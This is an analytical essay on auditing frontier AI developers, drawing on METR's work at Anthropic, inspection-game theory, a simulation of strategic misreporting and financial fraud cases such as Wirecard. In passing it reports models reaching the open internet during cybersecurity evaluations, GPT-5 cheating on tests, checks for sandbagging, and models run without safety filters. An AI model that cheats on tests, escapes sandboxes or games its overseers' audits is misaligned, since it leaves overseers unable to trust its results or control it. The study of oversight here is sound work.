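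A document review can't establish whether a filter is running. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions. An auditor also can't always tell what a policy requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that its policy was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Two outside commentators thought the wording was clear. Without a standard from outside the company, an auditor could only report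 the disagreement.

How much a sample of logs can show depends largely on how common the failure is. If one transcript in 100 shows a problem, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one example. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance falls to 3 percent. AI models can now search every transcript instead. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reported that Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet.

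A bigger sample doesn't help when the system has recorded nothing. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the log with a separate count of the traffic. The outside workers' platforms had no recorded flags across 133 million exchanges, although some workers were trying to draw out dangerous answers as part of their job. A working filter would almost certainly have caught some of those attempts, so the absence of flags should have prompted questions.

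Reruns are the best remedy for a developer reporting only its favourable results, because the auditor has no reason to stop at the first passing result. At AAL-1 the auditor might repeat a few headline tests through the ordinary interface. At AAL-2 the auditor could also ask for every earlier run, including the failures. A rerun can mislead if the model performs below its ability. When METR checked GPT-5 for this, an AI review of the model's reasoning helped it judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also detected many cases of the model cheating on the tests.

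An auditor with the release records could have checked the Google and xAI cases without any of this effort, by comparing Google's evaluation date and model version with the product on sale, and xAI's score with the limit it had set itself. Records of internal releases are just as important, because a company can use a model internally for months before the public hears of it.

Interviews work best for facts close to the interviewee's job, such as who approved the last release and whether anyone looked at the test results first. They work badly for estimates. METR distrusted Anthropic's staff survey partly because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions that ask for estimates. An AAL-2 auditor should choose the interviewees and include the engineers who operate the controls as well as the people who wrote the policy.

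### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest example of a developer opening its records to an outsider is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the arrangements. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR got more access than it expected, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), but Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received hands-on access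 to the unreleased models.

METR's main public measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on "around twice" and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Adding private data on recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

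The public can check much less of this than METR could. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the project, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it also includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival could use such figures, but readers then have to trust METR on the central judgment. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

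Some other details affect how much to trust the result. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

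The assessment also exposed a problem in Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

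The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met if the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. It concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

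The August sentence left the public more reassured than the private figures justified, although a reader could defend it because 1.97 is less than two. The published facts don't require an intention to mislead, since caution about an uncertain number or wishful thinking might explain the sentence. Anthropic itself gave METR the document that revealed the gap, and a firm trying to conceal it would have had good reason to make the two versions agree first.

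### Internal audit

METR found the discrepancy about two and a half months after Anthropic published the report. A company can look for such errors sooner with an *internal audit* function, a team that checks the company's own controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers who run them. The practice dates from the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies and banks. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that AI developers adopt it, with auditors examining the model's behaviour, the systems around it (such as access controls and logs) and the decisions of the people in charge. The last two change more slowly than the model, so findings about them stay valid for longer.

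Internal auditors should in principle have unrestricted access, which few outsiders get, and they can repeat their audits. But the company pays them, and Gomez and colleagues say it is difficult to stay independent in a fast-moving firm whose founders still run it. Outsourcing the work makes the auditors more independent but exposes more of the company's secrets. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two approaches, with a chief auditor on staff who brings in outside specialists.

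A subtler weakness is that internal auditors usually plan their audits from a list of the organisation's known risks. Anthropic's February risk report left out the outside workers' platforms, so auditors planning from it would have had no reason to look at them. An internal audit team therefore needs some time to look at systems that nobody has listed as a risk.

Anthropic has tried something like an internal audit by AI. It gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check a draft section of the August report for omissions and misstatements. The 24-minute review found the section largely faithful, but judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but said it would have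 needed more time to address two of them in detail. But the reviewer was one of the company's own models, assessing a report on the risks of such models, and it could not delay publication. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside audit of these reports, had not done so when the August report came out.

### Correction and repeat checks

A firm that didn't know about a fault will usually want to fix it once someone points it out. A sensible first response to negligence is therefore to require a correction by a deadline and then check again. Punishing honest disclosures heavily would give firms a reason to look less hard for faults. Anthropic says it disclosed its filter failure partly so that other developers would check for the same gap, and regulators should want more disclosures like it.

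The second check matters as much as the correction. Bot Mutiny reports that after METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI, the company said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this. An overseer who stopped there would again be relying on a written representation.

Repeating modest audits also makes them more informative. In the invented example of the careless developer, one clean report lowered the reader's estimate of the chance of a serious hidden problem from 50 percent to 29 percent. A second independent clean report would lower it to 14 percent and a third to 6 percent. For the developer that hides its problems, three clean reports would leave the estimate at 48 percent. These figures assume that each audit could catch what the previous one missed, which would not be true if three auditors all read the same empty log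 of flags.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show the benefit of checking a developer's work more than once. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. Two of them covered successive versions of the section on automated research. METR found a miscounted survey answer and a weak argument in the first version, and an understated speed-up in the second. Both errors made the company look safer. One would expect such errors from people who scrutinise bad news harder than good news, but if the pattern continued after several corrections, an overseer would have to reconsider whether the developer was merely careless.

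Annual audits are probably too rare. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly audit would be out of date for much of the year. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings come with stated conditions and expire automatically when those conditions fail. A new release or a serious incident would then trigger another audit, and automated monitoring would cover the parts that change fastest.

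This approach may seem too lenient, because a careless firm with a dangerous model can do as much harm as a dishonest one. Carelessness can also let in people with other motives, even if nobody at the firm is dishonest. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few workers exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned tasks. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without its blocking biology filters.

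The objection is right that when a model could help to cause irreversible harm, correction has to come before release. An overseer may need to hold the model back until the auditors have tested the repaired safeguard themselves. The danger of the model should therefore affect how often and how thoroughly they check, whatever they assume about the developer. But that doesn't mean they should treat a careless firm as a dishonest one. Sending a forbidden request through an affected account would probably have revealed that a setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters for 50,000 people, but searching for a secret data centre would not have.

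## Why can an audit that catches mistakes miss deliberate evasion?

Careless mistakes tend to recur, and nobody chooses where they fall, so an auditor can usually find some by sampling. Suppose a developer lists 100 training runs for the year, and 10 of them contain a lapse such as a skipped safety test. An auditor who picks 20 runs at random and examines them properly has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one lapse. Finding one is usually enough to make the auditor ask how many more there are.

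Suppose instead that the developer followed the rules in 99 runs and deliberately broke them in one. The same sample of 20 runs has only a 20 percent chance of including that run, and the auditor would have to examine 90 runs to raise the chance to 90 percent. If the developer left the run off the list, the chance is zero, even if the auditor examines every listed run.

The 20 percent figure also assumes that the auditor recognises the violation when they reach it. A careless team leaves an obvious gap in the records, but someone hiding a violation has probably filled it. If examining the altered records would reveal the problem 30 percent of the time, the overall chance of detection falls to 6 percent.

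Auditors can improve these odds by considering where a developer would gain most from a violation. Perhaps only 10 of the 100 runs are large enough to produce a model that would tempt the developer to break a rule. The auditor could examine all 10 and pick another 10 at random from the rest. If careless lapses are equally likely in every run, this sample is as good at finding them as a random sample of 20, and it includes any violation in the large runs. But the developer may then move the violation to a smaller run, which the auditor has only an 11 percent chance of examining. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) reports that arms control analysts found that inspectors should put the most effort where violators have the most to gain, and that the violations that still occur are concentrated there too.

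### How likely does detection have to be?

An audit that would probably miss a violation can still prevent it if the firm has enough to lose. The weighing of gain against loss that governs Aumann and Lindell's covert party also gives the detection probability that an auditor has to reach. If a firm gains b from an undetected violation, but forfeits b and pays a penalty F when caught, it can expect to make (1 − p)b − pF at a detection probability of p. This is zero or less when

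p ≥ b/(b + F).

A firm that cares only about expected profit will comply above that probability. The table uses an invented gain of 50, which could be in millions of dollars. In the last column, the firm keeps the gain even if it is caught, so the condition becomes p ≥ b/F.

| Penalty (F) | Detection needed if the firm forfeits the gain | Detection needed if the firm keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
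| 1 | 98% | No probability is high enough |
| 50 | 50% | 100% |
| 200 | 20% | 25% |
| 500 | 9% | 10% |

The random sample of 20 runs would therefore deter a single violation worth 50 only if the penalty were at least 200. If the firm could alter the records well enough to cut the auditor's chance of catching the violation to 6 percent, the penalty would have to be about 780.

A state can undo this deterrence by paying a developer's fines or stopping anyone from imposing them. As the penalty F approaches zero, the detection probability needed to deter the developer approaches 100 percent. At a penalty of 1, the auditor would have to examine 98 of the 100 runs and always recognise the violation if it was among them. If the developer also keeps the trained model, even certain detection doesn't deter it.

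The overseer then has to find a penalty that affects the government itself, such as the loss of an agreement it values, or reduce the gain from the violation, which earlier detection can do. In a model that Avenhaus describes for nuclear and chemical sites, a violator gains more the longer it goes undetected, so extra inspections during the year reduce the gain even if the penalty stays the same. Earlier detection helps less when the violator gets most of the benefit at once, for example by copying a finished AI model.

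The condition also assumes that the firm weighs the odds before it acts. A team that forgot to run a test made no such calculation, so a larger fine affects it only if managers respond by checking more carefully. Some managers would comply even if they were certain that nobody would discover a violation. The rest respond to the detection probability they believe they face, and they may have little idea of the actual probability.

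*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) tested how people form that belief. It put 675 volunteers into groups of three, in which one person could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross and another chose a detection probability between 25 and 85 percent. The first person knew the penalty, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but not the probability. By the formula above, a purely selfish person would leave the points alone only if they expected detection at least 94 percent of the time at the lowest penalty, or 44 percent at the highest.

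Higher penalties reduced taking, but people's average estimate of the detection probability hardly changed with the penalty, even in groups where the real probability rose with it. The behavior of volunteers playing for about €15 is weak evidence of how a company with a legal department would behave, but the result suggests that a regulator should tell firms how often it audits, because they may not infer this from the size of the fines.

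### Why do both sides randomise?

The deterrence condition treats the detection probability as fixed, but an overseer decides how often to inspect and may change that frequency once firms start to comply. Game theorists model this as an *inspection game*. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to studies of arms control in the 1960s and treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data.

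Suppose a firm gains 50 from a violation and pays a penalty of 500 if caught. An inspection costs the overseer 10, and a violation does 100 of harm unless an inspection catches it in time. If the overseer never inspected, the firm would always violate, and the overseer would want to start inspecting. If the overseer always inspected, the firm would always comply, and the overseer would want to stop inspecting to save money. Under any other predictable pattern, one of them would also have a reason to change.

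The game settles only when both the firm and the overseer are unpredictable. The firm violates 10 percent of the time, which makes the expected harm from skipping an inspection equal to the cost of inspecting, 10. The overseer inspects about 9 percent of the time, the rate at which the firm expects to gain nothing by violating. Neither can then do better by changing only its own behaviour, a situation called a *Nash equilibrium*. This is a useful description even if the firm doesn't choose at random, as long as the overseer can't predict when it will cheat.

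At a 10 percent violation rate, the overseer loses an average of 10 per period whether it inspects or not. It can do much better by publicly committing in advance to inspect 10 percent of the time. If the firm believes this commitment, it complies, because it would lose an average of 5 by violating. The overseer then spends an average of 1 per period on inspections and suffers no harm.

A promise to continue inspections is hard to keep. Once the firm complies, inspectors find nothing, and a finance ministry may conclude that it is paying for unnecessary visits. If the inspections stop, the firm has a reason to violate again. A law that fixes the number of inspections for several years would make the promise more believable than a regulator's statement of intent would.

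Commitment matters even more when inspections can produce false alarms. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) studies an inspector who compares the nuclear material a plant should have with the amount measured there. The two rarely match exactly, even at an honest plant, because of measurement error, so the inspector has to choose how large a gap should raise an alarm. A low threshold leads to false accusations, while a high one lets thefts pass as errors. An overseer comparing a developer's chip use with its declared training runs would face the same choice.

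Avenhaus and Zamir found no equilibrium in which the operator always complies. If the operator always complied, every alarm would be false, and the inspector would do better to stop raising them. But in a later version of the game, Avenhaus shows that an inspector who credibly announces the alarm threshold in advance can get full compliance, though the inspector has to accept a certain rate of false alarms.

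Inspectors also usually have fewer visits than periods to cover. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, worked out how to spread the visits when the other side can count them. The simplest case has two periods, one inspection, and a penalty for being caught that equals the gain from an undetected violation. The inspector should visit in the first period only a third of the time, because an early visit leaves the second period unguarded. A firm then does equally well by violating immediately or by waiting to see whether the inspector comes. The best schedule is the same whether or not the firm has already violated undetected, so the inspector can follow it without knowing.

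If the inspector can commit to such a schedule, the other side complies as long as any visits remain. After the last visit, it can break the rules without facing another inspection. An AI regulator with a published quota of audits could avoid this by keeping the right to make one more visit at any time.

### Do higher penalties reduce violations?

In the inspection game, raising the penalty reduces how often the overseer inspects but not how often the firm violates. With a penalty of 50 instead of 500, the overseer in the example would inspect 50 percent of the time instead of 9 percent, but the firm would still violate 10 percent of the time. The firm's violation rate has to balance the overseer's cost of inspecting against the harm that an inspection prevents, and the penalty affects neither.

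The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument in the early 1990s against the economist Gary Becker, who had suggested in 1968 that the best policy combined very high penalties with a low chance of being caught. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) recounts the dispute that followed. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen replied that the result depended on two special assumptions.

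One assumption was that the police and the criminals choose at the same time. If the police can announce a policy and stick to it, penalties matter again. In the example, an overseer who can commit to a policy has to inspect just over half the time when the penalty is 50, at a cost of about 5 per period, but only about 9 percent of the time when it is 500. The firm complies in both cases, so the higher penalty saves money without increasing violations.

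The other assumption was that each side has only two options, such as violating or complying. Real offenders can break the law a little or a lot, and police can vary their effort. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen found that when both sides choose from a continuous range, higher penalties do reduce crime. Tsebelis answered in 1993 with a model in which even large changes in the penalty had no effect.

Franckx then examined the case most favourable to Tsebelis, in which an agency can't commit and a firm chooses among a few fixed levels of spending on compliance. Small changes in the fines did not affect how often the firm chose each level, but large changes could move it to different levels, so both sides of the dispute were partly right. In the same model, if an inspection costs the agency more than it gains from catching even the worst offender, the agency never inspects and the firm spends nothing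 on compliance, whatever the fine.

The paradox disappears when the inspector benefits from the penalty. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on Munich's public transport, the operator keeps the fines, so a higher fine makes each check more worthwhile. The share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. If a check costs €1, doubling the fine from €40 to €80 would halve fare-dodging from 2.5 to 1.25 percent.

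Laboratory experiments suggest that people are less strategic than the simple game assumes. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) divided 196 people into citizens, who could steal from each other, and inspectors, who could pay to catch them. Heavier punishment reduced inspection, as Tsebelis would have expected, but it also reduced theft. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015), a follow-up with 200 people, tested the other half of the theory by raising the rewards for inspectors. Theft fell, as the theory implied, but inspections rose when they should have stayed the same.

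Friehe and colleagues found nearly the opposite of the paradox. When someone in the group had chosen a high penalty, the person in charge of detection tended to choose a higher probability of detection too, although few groups used the highest penalties. There was no such link when a computer set the penalty at random. People may have seen a deliberately chosen penalty as a sign that enforcement mattered.

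The same game also appears in AI training. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained one language model to solve programming problems and another to check its answers. In their mathematical model, the solver's rate of good behaviour depends on the checker's incentives, and the checking rate depends on the solver's incentives, which is the pattern behind the paradox. They kept adjusting both models' rewards during training, which reduced false answers on programming tests by up to 52 percent compared with their best alternatives. A regulator can't adjust a company's incentives that often, but it can examine the auditor's incentives as well as the developer's.

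The strict version of the paradox is probably wrong for AI oversight, because a legislature can commit a regulator to a schedule and the experiments mostly show that penalties deter. But much of the theory concerns one enforcer facing many potential offenders. For instance, *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) models a permanent inspector facing a population of offenders who act for the short term and reason imperfectly. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and they can study their overseer for years.

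The paradox does reveal a weakness in relying on fines. METR, for example, has acknowledged that it could lose access to a company by criticising its redactions. A higher fine for the company would not reduce that risk to the auditor, and might increase it, because the company would have more to lose from an honest report.

### A simulation of repeated audits

Most of these models treat an inspection as a single yes-or-no choice, but a real developer reports figures repeatedly and has some control over how it calculates them. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates this kind of reporting over 12 rounds, equivalent to six years of half-yearly reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act. In each round the company reports a proportion, which for an AI developer could be the share of dangerous requests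 that its filters block. In some rounds the auditor compares the reported proportion with the true value and flags the report if the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Burnat and Davidson tested five ways of misreporting against five audit policies. For three of these strategies, each overstating the result by five percentage points, the table shows the average number of rounds before the auditor flagged a report. The company knew the audit dates or, under escalation, the dates of the initial audits and the rule for adding more.

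| Audit policy | Overstates in every round | Overstates only between audits | Overstates using a small sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.0 | Never | Never |
| An audit every third round | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Four randomly chosen rounds | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| An audit every third round, with a minimum sample size | 2.0 | Never | 2.0 |
| Two audits, then one every round after a suspicious gap | 4.0 | Never | Never |

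The middle column shows a *coverage failure*, where the auditor never checks the rounds in which the company misreports. Random audit dates didn't help when the company knew them in advance. When Burnat and Davidson kept the dates secret, the auditor caught the company in all 30 simulations. Detection took an average of 1.3 rounds if the company overstated every time, and 2.1 if it tried to guess the audit dates and reported honestly on the dates it guessed.

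The regulator can commit to a policy in advance and still keep the audit dates secret. It can announce that it will audit 4 rounds in 12, which gives firms a reason to comply, without revealing which 4. Secrecy is harder to keep if the people being inspected learn to recognise the inspectors. Munich's ticket inspectors recovered only about half of their cost in 1997, according to the city treasurer, and Avenhaus suspects this was partly because habitual fare-dodgers recognised them in time.

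AI auditors can often get the same benefit without surprise visits. If a developer has to lodge its records with an outsider before the auditor draws the sample, it can't tailor them to the sample, just as the sender in Aumann and Lindell's protocol can't tailor the scrambled copies. This protects only the records the developer lodges.

The last column shows a *precision failure* (Burnat and Davidson call it a granularity failure). The auditor checks the right round but has too little evidence to show that anything is wrong. A figure based on 1,000 cases has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points when the true value is near one half, so the auditor can detect a five-point overstatement. With 100 cases the margin is about 9.8 points, and the same overstatement could be chance. Auditing every round wouldn't solve this, because each report would be just as imprecise.

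Requiring at least 500 cases solved the problem at the first audit. But the auditor then also flags an honest company that has only 300 cases to report, so a regulator would need a way to excuse genuinely small developers. This may be less of a problem for AI safety tests than for social media platforms, because an auditor can often generate more test prompts.

Escalation also helps, but only if something triggers it. The auditor planned two audits and would audit every remaining round if it saw a gap of more than four points. Against a company that overstated every time, this left four rounds unaudited, compared with eight when the auditor checked every third round. Against a company with a small sample, the auditor became suspicious and audited eight times, but the evidence was never strong enough for a formal finding. A company that behaved well at the two planned audits never triggered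 escalation. Burnat and Davidson suggest a policy that would respond to both sample sizes and past gaps, but they haven't tested one.

More audits also mean more false alarms. When an honest company's reports contained ordinary sampling error, four audits produced at least one false flag 17 to 20 percent of the time. A stricter standard of proof cut this to 6.5 percent or less, but it let a company that reported the most flattering of five defensible estimates escape detection for 4.2 rounds on average instead of 2.7.

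These results are synthetic. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers partly to make the failures appear, and did not fit them to any company's behaviour. Their simulation does not include gains or penalties or solve for an equilibrium, so it can't show which strategy a real firm would prefer or how common each one is. It also gives the auditor the true value in every audited round. An AI auditor may have to get that value from the developer's own systems, and none of the five policies would help if those systems gave the wrong value.

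## How does financial enforcement deal with firms that deceive their auditors?

Financial auditors have always worked from records that the audited company keeps. A listed company publishes accounts every year and pays an outside accounting firm to give an opinion on whether they are reliable. Investors and lenders act on that opinion, so a company in trouble has a strong reason to mislead its auditors.

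Many countries base their auditing rules on standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its standard on fraud, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to financial periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, so for many companies it will first affect their 2027 accounts. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow a counterpart, *AS 2401*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

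### What auditors must presume about every client

Both standards require *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no *material* misstatement (roughly, one serious enough to influence a reader's decisions). Fraud differs from error only in being intentional. Booking a January sale in December is an error if a clerk misread the date, but fraud if a sales director changed it to meet a target. The auditor has to look for both, but doesn't decide whether anyone broke the law.

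The IAASB acknowledges that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error. They are also more likely to miss fraud by managers than by other employees, because managers can alter records and override controls.

Auditors therefore have to work with *professional scepticism*, a questioning attitude towards the evidence. The PCAOB tells them to remember that fraud could be present, regardless of their past experience with the company or their beliefs about its managers. They should "avoid assumptions that management is honest or dishonest". This makes it easier for an auditor to ask for a bank's own records without accusing anyone, because other clients get the same request.

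The international standard adds two presumptions. The first is that managers at any company might override its controls, which the auditor must treat as a fraud risk even if it seems remote. The second is that a company might misstate its revenue. An auditor can set this second presumption aside, but must record why.

Because of the risk of override, some work is compulsory in every audit. The auditor gets evidence that the list of bookkeeping entries is complete, then tests individual entries. The auditor also asks whether unusual transactions had a real business purpose, and compares the previous year's estimates with what later happened. Estimates that all erred in the company's favor may indicate bias. An AI auditor could do the same with a developer's past forecasts of its models' capabilities.

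Auditors also have to make some of their work unpredictable. The PCAOB suggests counting cash or inventory without warning, or counting inventory at every site on the same day so that the company can't move it from one to the next. Another check it mentions is whether a stack of boxes is hollow.

Auditors must investigate further if, for example, managers contradict each other or there are signs that a document may not be genuine, such as a file last edited after the date the company said it was final. They must treat any allegation of fraud as suspected fraud, whoever makes it. The IAASB also gives examples in which managers obstruct access to records, staff or customers, and the auditor treats this as a possible attempt at concealment.

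Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor then has to decide whether to do more work and whether to re-examine earlier audits. If the auditor finds a misstatement due to fraud, everything the managers have said becomes less reliable. For this reason, fraud by a senior manager ordinarily counts as material however small the amount. An auditor who can't get enough evidence may have to refuse a clean opinion or, in exceptional cases, resign.

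A good enough forgery may never set off these triggers for deeper work. Auditors don't have to search for forgeries unless something makes them suspicious, and the PCAOB notes that they rarely authenticate documents and aren't trained as experts in doing so.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. The cases came from shareholder lawsuits, excluding those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. Dyck, Morse and Zingales read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the alleged fraud. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually described as the whistleblower.

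Employees uncovered 17 percent of the frauds, while journalists and regulators outside finance each uncovered 13 percent. Auditors uncovered 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American enforcer, only 7 percent. Dyck and colleagues attribute this mostly to how hard it is to find the evidence. Employees come across it at work, while an outside investigator has to search for it.

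Incentives also discouraged people from exposing fraud. An auditor who exposed a fraud was more likely to lose the client than one who stayed silent, much as METR risks losing access. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82 percent said they were fired, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed.

Financial rewards seem to have offset some of these costs. Under the False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. Such fraud is common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the fraud cases in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The difference remained after controlling for other features of the industries, though the evidence isn't experimental. A 2002 law that protected whistleblowers without paying them had no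 visible effect.

The auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent after a stricter American fraud standard and the scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The rise is encouraging, but the standard may account for only part of it, because many companies also changed auditors in those years and auditors were afraid of missing another fraud like Enron's.

A study of known frauds misses those that nobody found and those that a board stopped before they became public. It may also undercount the employees who exposed fraud, since a journalist's source can stay secret. Nearly all the cases settled without an admission, so Dyck and colleagues could not tell deliberate fraud from gross negligence or mistakes.

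A much larger survey, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, points the same way. It covers 2,402 fraud cases in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43 percent of them, internal audits 15 percent and external audits about 2 percent. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from customers and suppliers. In the Asia-Pacific region, 85 percent of the victim organisations had external audits, but practically none of the 143 frauds there first came to light through those audits.

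The survey is good evidence that insiders notice fraud, but it provides little evidence of how well an audit would catch a company whose leaders are lying. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated, so the sample isn't random, and it includes only completed investigations with a known culprit. Most of the cases were thefts from an employer, with a median loss of $104,000, which is often too small for an outside auditor to look for. Only 6 percent involved false financial statements, the nearest equivalent to an AI developer that misleads its overseer.

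### How much fraud does nobody find?

The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, gave researchers a rare chance to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American listed companies. After November 2001, its clients had to find new auditors. Journalists, investors and the clients' own boards also had reason to suspect them. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. It counted only frauds that began before the scandal and came to light by the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred companies from starting them.

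The calculation is short. Suppose that both groups had committed fraud equally often, and that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients. Then

share of frauds normally detected = (share of other companies caught) ÷ (share of former Andersen clients caught).

For example, if 1 percent of ordinary companies and 3 percent of Andersen's former clients were caught committing fraud, normal scrutiny would detect one fraud in three. The result depended on the definition of misconduct.

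| Measure of misconduct | Cases | Share detected in normal times |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped to reveal | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits of all kinds | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement cases | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues trust the top two rows most, because a new auditor is well placed to find that kind of misconduct. Pooling them gives a detection rate of 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. Lawsuits revealed fraud at about 3.4 percent of large companies in an average year, so at that detection rate the true share would be about 10 percent.

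The normal detection rate is lower than a third if the new auditors missed some frauds, and higher if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest to begin with. Dyck and colleagues checked the second possibility with eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no significant sign of extra fraud. The two groups also looked alike again in 2004 to 2006, once the special attention had faded. These checks are reassuring, but they rely on accounting patterns and on frauds that someone eventually caught. The first row of the table is also based on only 21 cases, and "fraud" again means alleged fraud.

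There are too few frontier AI developers to repeat this comparison across companies, but an overseer could try it within one. Suppose an ordinary audit finds lapses in 3 percent of a developer's training runs, and a second team examines a random selection of runs far more thoroughly and finds lapses in 9 percent. The ordinary audit is catching at most about a third of the runs with lapses. This method would measure only what auditors miss among the runs the developer declares.

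### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the DAX, the country's leading share index, in 2018. It said that partner firms in Asia processed payments for it and that a trustee held much of the resulting profit in escrow accounts. By the end of 2019 these accounts supposedly contained €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet.

The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts for years. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that from 2016 to 2018 EY did not ask OCBC, the Singapore bank said to hold much of the cash, to confirm the balances directly. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee. If that is right, EY's evidence about the bank came from people whose honesty it had to check, and more screenshots from them would have added almost nothing.

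Wirecard later said the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. When EY asked about it for the audit of the 2019 accounts, both banks replied that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents showing its balances were false. The Philippine central bank said none of the money appeared to have entered the country's financial system. EY refused to sign the accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days. EY said it was the target of an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

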